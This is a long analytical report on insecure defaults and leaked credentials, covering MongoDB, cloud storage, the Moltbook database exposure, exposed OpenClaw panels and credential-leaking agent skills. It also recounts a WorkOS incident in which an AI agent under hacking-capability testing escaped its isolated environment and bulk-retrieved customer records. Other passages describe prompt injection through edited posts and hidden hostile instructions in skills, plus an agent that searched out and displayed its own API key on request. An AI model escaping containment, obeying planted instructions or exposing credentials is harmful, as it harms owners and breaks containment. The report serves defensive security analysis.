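Many security engineers think safe defaults work better than warnings, since a default also protects people who never read the warning. The longest record on this is that of MongoDB, a widely used database program. By default, its early versions accepted connections from any network address and required no password. A user reported the danger in February 2012, and the first change to the default came more than two years later, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a post by Shodan, which runs a search engine for internet-connected machines.

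In July 2015 Shodan found nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases open without a password. By December there were at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was a recent one. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* concluded that users were overriding the safer default or carrying old settings into new versions. Another possible reason is that some users never got the safer default. MongoDB's documentation says that from version 2.6 to 3.4, only the official packages for certain Linux systems restricted connections to the local machine by default.

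In January 2017 attackers began wiping open databases and demanding ransoms. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them already held to ransom. MongoDB 3.6, announced that November, made local-only connections the default everywhere. In January 2026, a Shodan search reported in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026) found more than 200,000 visible MongoDB servers, about 3,100 of them without access control. The number without access control was over 90% lower than in a Shodan count from December 2015.

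The default probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it. Many owners will also have secured their servers because they had lost a database to ransom. No count from just before and just after version 3.6 separates the two effects. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a scan of 67.7 million addresses in 2019 and 2020, found 12,276 misconfigured databases, but it covered several database programs and only some cloud providers.

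The new default closed the network connection but did not require a password, so a user who reopens the connection can be exposed again. On MongoDB's website, Ottenheimer quotes the company's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, who admitted that the default could not help these users. Some people now reopen the connection without noticing, by copying somebody else's settings. Morag found 763 ready-made software images on Docker Hub, a public library, that set MongoDB to accept connections from any address. Two of the projects had more than 15,000 downloads each.

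The evidence is weaker for S3. Buckets were already private by default, and in April 2023 Amazon added a block on public access to new buckets, which rejects public settings until the owner removes it. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of buckets with such a block rose from 73% to 79% in Datadog's data, while the share that were public went from 1.5% to 1.48%. If nearly all new buckets had stayed private, growth in the number of buckets should by itself have reduced the public share. Either owners removed the block from many new buckets, perhaps to host websites, or the mix of customers changed. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reported in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that adoption of the block was leveling off and that the default doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023.

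Microsoft's Azure looks better. The public share of its storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in the year to September 2024, which Datadog links to a new default for storage accounts created after November 2023. That default probably doesn't explain the whole drop. For new private containers alone to dilute the share that far, the total number of containers would have had to almost double within the year, so it seems likely that some owners also closed old ones.

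The third case returns to Capital One. A virtual server at Amazon obtains its role's credentials from an internal address called the instance metadata service. The original version supplied them in response to a simple request, so an attacker who could trick the server into passing on a request might receive them. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a second version that requires a session token, which an attacker usually can't obtain by tricking the server. But the old version kept working unless the customer turned it off.

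Customers were slow to enforce the new version. According to Datadog (2023), 7% of virtual servers enforced it in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The share rose to 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025. In the 2024 data, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Amazon had meanwhile made it the default for one popular system image and given customers a setting that applied it to all new servers in a region. Newer servers may also belong to more careful customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the default.

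About 70% of servers that year had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, so the owners of more than a third of all servers could have turned the old one off without breaking anything but had not done so. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) no longer reports these figures or the share of public buckets. It does show that unsafe defaults also persist. Azure's service for running AI models creates long-lived keys automatically, and 97% of the organizations using it have not changed that setting.

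There is less evidence that warnings work. According to AusCERT, an Australian security organization, Amazon emailed the administrator of every account with a public bucket in July 2017. Continella and colleagues still found tens of thousands of listable buckets the following year, but nobody had made the same count before the email. More specific warnings do get results. El Yadmani and colleagues told the owners of 160 leaks that a working secret was exposed, and 95 of the leaks (59%) were fixed. Some owners closed the bucket but left the secret valid. The study did not compare these owners with any who received no warning.

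Changing a default mainly protects what people create afterward, whereas a warning can reach the owner of a bucket that has been open for years. All of this evidence concerns settings, and a measured fall in thefts would be more convincing. Still, the age comparison and the long decline of open MongoDB servers make a reasonable case for fixing the default first and then warning the owners of older systems.

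Developers of agent tools can act on this. *Same Name, Different Server*, a 2026 census of MCP servers, estimates that 6.8% are exposed without authentication, after correcting for false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from three recurring settings that are the easiest choices in current templates: accepting connections from any address, allowing requests from any website, and turning authentication off. The census recommends changing the templates.

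### WorkOS: a forgotten tool and an escaped agent

WorkOS sells login and user-management services that other companies build into their products, so an intruder in its production systems could affect many companies at once. In October 2026 an AI agent broke into an internal WorkOS tool that sales and support staff used to look up customer accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent had escaped its isolated test environment while a security researcher was using a program called ARTEX to test its hacking ability.

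The tool was supposed to be internal but answered requests from the internet. It accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for their own machines. Because the tool had no rate limit, the agent could retrieve records in bulk as soon as it logged in. The agent first got in on October 25 and retrieved the records in bulk on October 30. WorkOS found out later that day, after the retrieval had finished, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

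WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger built-in controls, but it had not moved this tool. As with the old buckets and servers, the safer default did not apply to a system that was already running.

The agent took business contact details, account histories, information about customers' use of WorkOS products, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. A few support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users. WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence of access to application data or production services. An outside forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only data in sales and support systems.

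The loss stopped there because the agent could obtain only what the tool could fetch, which was data from the company's customer-relationship, support and messaging systems. None of the controls that failed would have set that limit. A rate limit would have slowed the retrieval, and a stronger credential might have prevented it. But if the tool had also been able to query production, the same weak credential could have exposed customers' login data. Sales staff don't need that access, so the tool's purpose may have protected WorkOS as much as deliberate design did.

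The separation was not complete, because the sales and support systems also held information about how customers used the products, including the state of their login connections. WorkOS warned customers that attackers could use details from real conversations to make fraudulent requests look genuine. It also revoked or replaced the credentials for the services connected to the tool. The forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, but the assurance that no copy of the data remains comes from the researcher.

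## How one database setting exposed every agent on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in the last week of January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Its database lacked a set of access rules. Within days, anyone who inspected the code of the site's web page could read and change almost everything in the database, including the credentials of every registered agent. This flaw gave direct access to the production database, unlike the weak tool at WorkOS.

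Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a line of its code. He described what he wanted, and an AI assistant built it, a practice known as vibe coding. According to *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), an agent's owner signs it up by downloading a few files from the site, and Moltbook then generates an API key that lets the agent post. This key, or token, is a bearer credential.

### Why a public key can be safe

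On many websites, the browser sends requests to the company's server, and only the server queries the database. Supabase, the hosted database service behind Moltbook, also lets the browser query the database directly. The page includes a key that identifies the project. Supabase calls it a publishable key and expects strangers to find it.

According to Supabase's *Securing your data*, this is safe as long as row-level security is on and its rules are sound. The database first identifies the requester. A logged-in user's request carries a signed login token as well as the publishable key, while an anonymous visitor's request carries only the key. The database then checks whether that kind of visitor may read or change the table at all. Finally, row-level security tests each row against rules called policies. A policy for private messages might release a row only to the message's sender or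 recipient, so the same request could return ten messages to one user and none to a stranger.

If row-level security is on but nobody has written a policy, the database returns no rows. If it is off, the database skips the row-by-row check, so a stranger can read or change every row in any table where anonymous visitors have that permission. The publishable key then works much like Supabase's secret key, which bypasses row-level security and must stay on a server.

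Supabase intends its publishable keys to be included in web pages, though Kirk says Moltbook included its key by mistake. *Hacking Moltbook*, the fullest account of the exposure, by the cloud security company Wiz, blames missing row-level security. Using only the publishable key, Wiz requested agents' tokens from the database and received them as if it were an administrator.

Supabase's defaults may explain the omission. The newsletter writer Pablo Stanley notes that Supabase turns on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL, the standard database language. Coding assistants usually write SQL. Wiz does not say how Moltbook's tables were created.

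### What strangers could read and change

Wiz estimated that about 4.75 million records were open. They differed greatly in what a thief could do with them:

| Exposed | Amount | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | About 1.5 million | Post and send messages as the agent, on Moltbook only |
| Claim tokens and verification codes | One set per agent | Take over an agent that its owner had not yet claimed |
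| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Identify owners and send them fraudulent messages |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them and use any credentials inside |
| Posts | All | Rewrite what other agents read |

The total of about 35,000 email addresses appears to combine two groups. The database revealed the addresses of just over 6,000 owners, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2026), and Wiz found another 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned product for developers. The database listed about 17,000 owners, so most apparently had no address on file.

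The claim tokens mattered because few owners had finished setting up their agents. Moltbook asked owners to confirm their agents by posting on Twitter, but they had confirmed only a little over 16,000, according to Gizmodo's *It Turns Out 'Social Media for AI Agents' Is a Security Nightmare*. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Gizmodo that a thief could have claimed any of the other 1.47 million agents before its owner did.

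### What 1.5 million tokens were worth

Although 1.5 million is a fair count of the tokens, it is a poor measure of harm because each token opened one Moltbook account, and most of those accounts were probably worth very little. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and owners had 88 each on average. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a threat researcher at Wiz, had his own agent register a million accounts. If those accounts are part of the 1.5 million, he created two-thirds of the total.

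Some early coverage gave a much lower number. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quoted an academic who put the number of agents at 770,000, while O'Reilly had already put the number of exposed records at 1.49 million. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier reading of the site's counter, which was rising quickly.

Counting active agents gives a better idea of the loss. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected posts and comments from January 27 to March 29 and found 175,036 different agents among their authors. The true number is somewhat higher, because Moltbook returned only about 100 comments per request, which left the longest threads incomplete. Still, most registered agents seem never to have written anything. In the expected-loss calculation, an idle account with no followers has a value close to zero, even if it is easy to break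 into. A few accounts had a much higher value. O'Reilly pointed to the agent of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with 1.9 million followers on X, whose name could have made a cryptocurrency scam more convincing.

A thief could use the OpenAI keys found in private messages to run models at the owner's expense, even after Moltbook closed access to its database. Wiz also mentions other companies' credentials in the messages but doesn't say how many it found or whether they worked.

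The 1.5 million exposed tokens were Moltbook's own. Some secondary reports say they included keys for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI is the only outside provider whose keys Wiz mentions in its post. The exposed database key opened only Moltbook's database, so to abuse an outside AI service, a thief would still have had to find a key for that service in the messages. Other accounts don't make this distinction clear. In *Moltbook, Part 2*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, a guest describes abuse of outside AI services as a consequence of the exposed database key.

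Agents also leaked credentials in public, where anyone could read them without using the database flaw. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook's posts and comments and found 572 strings from 101 agents that looked like API keys, at least one of them in Anthropic's format. A matching format does not prove that a key works. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from 12 days, also found password-like strings and seed phrases, the lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet.

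### How an edited post reaches other agents

An attacker with a stolen token can control the account it belongs to. An attacker who can edit posts can also reach agents whose tokens nobody copied, by putting a prompt injection in a post they read. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which can give an agent access to its owner's accounts, so one edited post could expose a mailbox or cloud account whose credentials Moltbook had never stored. The database's blast radius therefore includes every agent that reads its posts and the owners' accounts those agents can use.

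*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) points out that a post's visibility on Moltbook depends on upvotes from other agents, so a malicious post must appeal to them before it can do much damage. An attacker who can edit the database can get around this by changing a post that is already popular.

O'Reilly described how an attacker with a stolen token could also plant instructions in an agent's post history, which the agent may later read and trust as its own words. Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every half hour. At that pace, many active agents could have read a planted instruction before Moltbook's maintainer could remove it.

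The reach of such an attack would have depended on how many agents obeyed the edited post. As an illustration, suppose 20,000 agents read the post, one in a hundred follows it, and each agent that does can use eight of its owner's credentials. The attacker then reaches 1,600 credentials by editing one database row. Fortune (2026) wrote of potentially millions of agents, which looks too high given how few were active. Wiz wrote of thousands. Wiz's test only replaced a post's text with a harmless notice, so it confirmed write access but not that agents would act on what they read.

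### Four fixes in just over three hours

O'Reilly found the open database independently of Wiz. He had already written to Schlicht about another weakness, and Schlicht had replied that he would give an AI whatever O'Reilly sent. About a day later, O'Reilly came across the database. He then showed it to 404 Media, whose article *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes how its reporter confirmed the flaw by updating O'Reilly's own Moltbook account with his permission.

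Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on January 31 and reported the missing rules 18 minutes later. Moltbook then closed the database in four steps:

| Time (UTC) | What the fix closed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 23:29 | Tables of agents, owners and site administrators | Private messages, editing of posts, and data from the developer product |
| 00:13 | Messages, notifications, votes and follows | Editing of posts, and data from the developer product |
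| 00:44 | Editing of posts | 29,631 sign-up addresses, identity checks and developers' apps |
| 01:00 | All remaining tables | None, but copied credentials could still work |

After the first fix, strangers could no longer read the agents' tokens, but for another 44 minutes they could still read the messages that contained OpenAI keys. The second fix closed the messages but still let strangers change posts, which Wiz discovered 18 minutes later. Wiz found the sign-up list only after the third fix. Moltbook was repairing each group of tables as the exposure was discovered. It could have closed them all at once by denying anonymous access to every table and then reopening the public ones, though the site might have stopped working for an hour or two.

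The last fix came three hours and 12 minutes after Wiz's first message, which is fast for a site run by a handful of people. But it could not retrieve any tokens already copied. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed, but does not say whether anyone else had accessed it. Two parties found the flaw separately within days of the launch, so others may well have found it too.

Sources disagree about whether Moltbook reset the tokens. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that the site went offline for a time and reset them all. O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed the tokens had not changed, because a reset would lock out every agent and Moltbook could not send out new tokens unless it had recorded the owners' contact details. Wiz's timeline lists no reset. Either way, owners who had pasted an OpenAI key into a message had to replace it at OpenAI.

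### Which safeguards would have helped

Four ordinary safeguards would each have changed the outcome. The table shows the effect of adding one and leaving everything else as it was:

| Safeguard | Agent tokens | Emails and messages | OpenAI keys in messages | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access denied by default | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Tokens stored as hashes | Useless if copied, but replaceable | Exposed | Exposed | Open to changes |
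| Secrets filtered from messages | Exposed | Exposed | Mostly absent | Open to changes |
| No anonymous writing | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Protected from direct changes |

Denying access by default would help most. O'Reilly said two SQL statements would have protected the tokens. But developers have to loosen that default for a site to work. With every table closed, Moltbook's front page would have shown no posts, so Schlicht's assistant would have had to write a policy allowing access. The easiest policy lets everyone read everything in a table, which would have been correct for posts but would have exposed the messages again.

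Hashing the tokens would have stopped intruders from copying usable ones, even with the database open. Moltbook only had to check the tokens, so it did not need readable copies. An intruder who could write to the table could still have replaced an agent's hash with the hash of a made-up token. That would have locked out the real agent, which an owner might notice, whereas a copied token leaves no such sign. Hashing would have done little for the verification codes. The one in Wiz's example ends in four characters, each a letter or digit, which allows about 1.7 million combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

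A filter on messages could have blocked most of the credentials for other services. Keys from the big providers have recognizable formats, and *The Moltbook Files* used an automated search for such formats to find credentials in public posts. Ordinary passwords are harder to detect. The same filter on public posts would have helped owners whose agents published their keys, whether or not the database was secure.

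Separating write permission from read permission would have kept strangers from editing popular posts. Supabase advises developers to grant each kind of user only the privileges it needs. These privileges are checked separately from row-level security, so they apply even if the row rules are missing. An intruder who could read the tokens could still have posted as any agent, so Moltbook would also have needed to hash the tokens. The two measures together would have blocked both ways of reaching the other agents, but there would still have been a serious leak of emails and messages. Developers can also turn off direct access to the database from the browser. Moltbook might have lost little by sending everything through a server instead, since its agents already posted through its own interface.

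### Whether Moltbook was typical

Moltbook's mistake was common. The best-documented precedent is Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests and often connects them to Supabase. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports finding in March 2025 that a Lovable-built site exposed its whole table of about 500 users. He and a colleague then checked the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and found 303 openings in 170 projects (10.3%), some of which exposed the developers' own API keys. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but he explained his method, and the result is probably an undercount because the scan covered only home pages and did not log in to anything.

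Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any policy but not whether the policy was right. When he returned to the first site in May, it now had row rules, but they restricted only logged-in users and not anonymous visitors, so he could add a record marked as paid without paying.

*CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that Lovable disputes it, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. That may settle liability, but many people use such a service because they cannot write database rules themselves, so they are unlikely to notice a missing one.

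Newer surveys suggest that the problem has persisted, though none gives a clear rate of open databases. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps that use Supabase and reports at least one critical flaw in 173 of them, or 16%. That figure is more useful than the 98% in the title, because about half of the flaws were low-severity or informational. Symbiotic sells security tools, and its critical flaws are not necessarily missing row rules.

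*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), an academic study of 1,186 flaws, found broken access control in 64% of the apps it examined, more than any other type of flaw. This category includes missing row-level access rules and many other failures to keep out unauthorized users. A simple site isn't necessarily safe, since small apps had about four times as many flaws per thousand lines of code as the largest.

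*5,000 vibe-coded apps just proved shadow AI is the new S3 bucket crisis* reports a much lower figure, but for a different measure. The security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps, databases and other assets made with tools such as Lovable and Replit, and about 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company information. Many of the others may have been public on purpose.

None of these surveys compares AI-built apps with similar apps written by people, so they don't show that AI made the mistake more common. Developers were leaving the databases behind mobile apps open long before vibe coding. Most apps with this flaw leak their own users' data, but Moltbook's exposed posts were also input for programs that held credentials for other services.

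In July 2025 Wiz found a different kind of flaw in Base44, another service for building apps. Outsiders could register for private apps, even those meant only for a company's own staff. They needed only the app's identifier, which was visible in its web address. The flaw was in the shared login system, so it affected every private app on the platform, including some that companies used for personnel work. One repair could therefore protect them all, whereas on Lovable the rules had to be right in each customer's database. Wix, which owns Base44, made the repair within a day and reported no sign of abuse.

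## Credentials on the agent's own machine, in its context and in its skills

The credentials that Moltbook never stored, such as those for an owner's mailbox, code and cloud accounts, stayed on the machine where the owner ran the agent. That machine holds far fewer credentials than a platform's database, but the agent can use all of them, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent.

### Control of the agent means control of the accounts

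OpenClaw keeps its chat tokens, model keys and OAuth tokens on the machine it runs on. The owner manages it through a control panel, a web page that OpenClaw serves. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), an analysis by the security company Hunt.io, describes these panels as storing API credentials for several AI services.

An intruder who gets into the panel can use the connected accounts without seeing any credentials, because OpenClaw makes authenticated calls for whoever instructs it. As Cruz explains in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight, someone who controls the agent can read and send the owner's mail, copy or alter code in an employer's repositories, and switch the owner's lights on and off at home. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* adds that this abuse can blend into normal activity,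 since the agent's actions may look legitimate.

The intruder can often obtain the credentials too. Cruz asked Bitsight's own OpenClaw instance for its configuration file, and the reply did not include the key for Anthropic's models. When he asked for the key itself, the agent searched configuration files and environment variables until it found it, then displayed it. This was one test on one instance, and a more cautious model might have refused. But OpenClaw can also run commands and read files, so an intruder may not need the model's cooperation. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy server who saw the more sophisticated attackers ignore the model and connect directly to the program behind it.

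Taking the panel offline stops an intruder who was only using the accounts through the agent, for example to send mail. If the intruder also copied an API key or refresh token, that credential keeps working from any other machine until somebody revokes it.

### How a private assistant ends up on the public internet

Censys, an internet-scanning company, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the control panel accepts connections from any network as soon as it is installed. Censys is probably right, because Cruz describes a setup in which the owner chooses to accept connections from other machines and then has to get past further obstacles.

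Many owners want to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rent a cheap cloud server and open the panel to the internet. OpenClaw refuses unencrypted remote connections, so some owners turn this check off. Others install a relay program on the same machine to forward connections from the internet to the panel. OpenClaw then treats every visitor as a local user, and the panel can end up with no login.

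Without a relay, OpenClaw still requires a password or token from remote visitors, but it sets no minimum strength, and Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Versions released before the program was renamed from Moltbot at the end of January 2026 also let owners turn authentication off, and the number of Moltbot instances online was still growing in early February. As with MongoDB, a local-only default did not protect owners who deliberately allowed remote connections.

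### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from about 21,000 to almost half a million. They cover different dates and measure different things, and the companies that produced them all sell security products or services.

Censys found 21,639 instances on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. It searched for control panels whose page title contained either of the program's two earlier names, so it would have missed panels that already displayed the new name. It also could not count instances that owners reached through a tunnel.

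Bitsight scanned the whole internet every day from January 27 to February 8 and found more than 30,000 distinct OpenClaw instances. This total includes every instance seen during that period, so fewer than 30,000 may have been online at once. The scans checked only OpenClaw's default port, the numbered channel on which the program normally listens, and would have missed panels on other ports.

SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. That is about 1.4 instances per address, so there may be far fewer machines than instances. SecurityScorecard says it found more than 40,000 instances in its first 24 hours of scanning. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports that the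 total soon passed 135,000. SecurityScorecard attributes the rise to new users, but part of it may be older instances that the scan had not yet found.

Later counts are lower. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live instances on March 31. It describes a sharp fall since February and attributes the fall to repeated warnings and changes by some operators. Some people had probably also stopped experimenting. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) gives the most recent figure, from Censys's annual report, as more than 54,000 exposed control panels in July 2026.

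| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Instances | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Panels with one of the two older names |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | All instances seen during the period, default port only |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances at 28,663 addresses |
| Soon afterward | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | A running total |
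| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | Instances that answered a probe that day |
| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Control panels |

The figure of almost half a million does not fit this series. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks got it from a Censys search during an interview at the 2026 RSAC security conference, and said the same search had returned 230,000 a week earlier. Censys's own count for March 31, about an eighth as large, is the better estimate because Censys counted machines that responded as OpenClaw does, whereas Maor's search may have matched any record that mentioned the program.

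These counts cannot be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw without exposing it. They therefore cannot be used to check the 2% annual risk assumed earlier for users who host their own agents.

### Reachable, unauthenticated, vulnerable and robbed

An exposed panel may still block unauthorized users. Most of the instances that Censys found in January required a token before showing anything useful, but Censys did not publish how many required nothing. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) mentions more than 1,800 instances that leaked API keys, credentials and other data, but it is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary in a database of news reports.

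A login also does not help if the program has a flaw that lets an intruder bypass it. SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, where an outsider can run programs on the machine. News reports from the time put the vulnerable share at 63%, but 12,812 is 32% of 40,214, so the 63% must include other flaws or use a different total. SecurityScorecard's own post gives 35.4%. Strobes, another security vendor, reports that 78% of exposed panels still carried one of the older names, and infers that these probably lacked the security patches released around the last renaming. These estimates rely on recognizing old versions from outside, without trying to break in, and may include instances whose settings prevent the flaws from working.

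The number of owners who lost credentials is unknown. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, and SiliconANGLE took this to mean that some of those environments had already been compromised. But cloud companies reassign addresses, so the breach may have involved a previous customer, or it may have happened before anyone installed OpenClaw there. Strobes reports about 53,300 exposed instances on infrastructure with a breach history. That is nearly a hundred times as many, which suggests that a looser definition of a link is a more likely explanation than more thefts.

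A scan from outside can reveal a page title and sometimes a version number, but not whether an intruder has already got in. Attackers are certainly looking for targets. The decoy server that Cruz mentions received its first probes within minutes. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, examined 14 days of logs from a small web server. It hosted no MCP servers or configuration files for AI assistants, but someone had systematically searched it for both.

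### Automation platforms and MCP servers

People use n8n to connect AI models to services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, and it stores the credentials for all of them. Censys found 113,926 n8n servers on the internet in July 2026, more than twice the number for OpenClaw (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*). About 77,000 of them, or 76% of those whose version Censys could read, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was about four months out of date. Censys based its figures on version numbers and cautions that exposure alone does not prove that a server is vulnerable or compromised.

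MCP servers need two kinds of protection. A server may hold a credential for the service behind it, and it may also require one from the agent that calls it. Ganesan cites an analysis of open-source servers in which most needed credentials but few used OAuth. That analysis concerns the credentials servers use for the services behind them.

More recently, Censys found 12,520 MCP servers at 8,758 addresses that let anyone connect without credentials, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). If such a server holds a key to a company's database, a stranger can query the database through it without seeing the key. Multiplying this count by the share of servers that themselves need credentials would not show how many open servers hold such keys, because the share comes from published code and the count from running servers. People may also be more willing to leave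 a server open if it only returns weather forecasts.

### Where a secret goes once it enters a conversation

Suppose the developer from the earlier errand pastes her GitHub token into the chat because that is quicker than setting up a connection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* divides what can happen into five stages: the secret enters the system, the system copies it, something triggers its disclosure or misuse, the service accepts it, and the token keeps working outside the conversation.

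The agent program immediately copies her message into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. If the model runs in the cloud, the provider receives that text and usually receives the conversation again with every later step. How long the provider keeps a record depends on its terms and the customer's settings. The agent program also saves the conversation on her disk and may write it to a log. If she has connected a monitoring service, that service may keep another copy.

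The agent makes more copies of the token by using it. It might pass the token as a command argument, which other programs on the machine may be able to read and the agent's own logs may record. It might write the token into a script that the user might later publish. If a call fails, the error message may repeat the request, including the token, and go back into the context. An agent with long-term memory may save the token as a useful fact and retrieve it weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

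Deleting her original message may leave every other copy in place. Logs and memory stores are designed to keep data for later retrieval, so it is hard to be sure that no copies remain. Revoking the token at GitHub makes all the copies useless at once and is usually quicker than looking for them.

The paper argues that a system can prevent the first two stages entirely by keeping the secret out of both the model's context and the environment where its code runs. An agent without the secret could still carry out any harmful action that its connection allows. The paper comes from Corvic, which sells a credential vault, and it analyzes what can happen in the five stages without measuring how often it does. Cruz's test shows that asking users not to paste secrets isn't enough. His key entered the conversation because the agent could read the place where it was stored.

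### Secrets in skills

Skills can also bring credentials into the agent's context, often without the owner or the skill's developer noticing. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw comes with dozens of skills, and users can install more from ClawHub, a public directory. A skill's scripts typically run with whatever permissions the agent already has.

The most detailed measurement is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. On February 12, 2026, they collected all 170,226 current and past skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, and randomly sampled 17,022. They excluded 8,343 in which a search found no words or patterns connected with credentials. They then searched the rest for signs of unsafe handling, such as code that passed a secret to a logging or network function, or instructions for the agent to send one somewhere, which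 left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers ran each candidate skill in an isolated environment with the coding agent Claude Code and fake credentials. Each skill got its own marked set of credentials, so the researchers could recognize a leak and trace it to the skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material it had to read. A skill qualified for manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that qualified and judged 907 harmless, because those skills sent credentials only where their documentation said they would and where their task required it.

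The remaining 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate issues. Developers had been careless in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious. If the sample is representative, this method would have caught about 5,200 skills in the whole marketplace, give or take 400.

The careless skills had four kinds of fault, and some had more than one:

| Fault | Issues | Skills | Example |
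|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in printed output | 1,007 | 352 | A debugging line prints OAuth tokens |
| Secret written into the skill's own files | 249 | 107 | The code contains the developer's login cookie |
| Secret passed in an unsafe way | 110 | 77 | A command includes the key as an argument |
| Secret left behind in other files | 5 | 5 | A signing key stays in a shared temporary folder |

Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the 1,371 issues in careless skills and 59% of all 1,708. Developers often print values to check that their code works. In an ordinary program, the output appears on the developer's screen or in a log. An agent program adds it to the model's context, because the model needs the result of the code it has just run. A debugging line that prints the user's token therefore puts it into the conversation, where it can spread in the same way as a token the user pasted in.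 One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token. In the researchers' test, a hostile instruction in material the agent read was enough to extract both.

Chen and colleagues count a printed token as a leak because the skill did not need to show it to the model, but a thief would still have to extract it from the conversation or a log. They also write that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, but their test results support a lower figure of 283 that leaked consistently in ordinary use. In the other 237, the leak appeared in a hostile run but in no more than one of the three ordinary runs.

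The malicious skills are fewer but more dangerous, because they send credentials straight to an attacker or give the attacker control of the machine. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. Another, for cryptocurrency trading, contained a disguised command that downloaded a program, imitated a Mac password prompt and watched the clipboard for keys. In 76.3% of the 520 cases, a reviewer had to compare a skill's written instructions with its code to see the problem. A scanner that reads only the code would miss many of these, because code that sends a credential to a server may be doing what the instructions describe.

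Estimates vary of how common malicious skills are. The 83 in this sample are about one in 200, while an earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380, or about one in 630. The studies used different collections and definitions. Fortune reported that the research group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills uploaded to ClawHub within days. Most posed as cryptocurrency trading tools.

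The 3.1% is probably an undercount even for SkillsMP. The code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript in detail and could not follow a secret once a program copied it into another variable. Each run lasted at most two minutes, so a skill that waited longer before stealing anything would have passed. The figure may not apply to other marketplaces, or to agent programs that treat printed output differently. It also counts a skill with one user the same as a skill with 10,000, so it is a poor guide to the share of users affected.

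The study also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages (developers' notes on their changes) for 72% of the cases with a secret in the skill's files. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants are spreading the habit of leaving secrets in skill files. That may be true, but they don't report how many skills without such secrets had the same signs, so the 72% could just reflect how many skills on the marketplace were written with AI.

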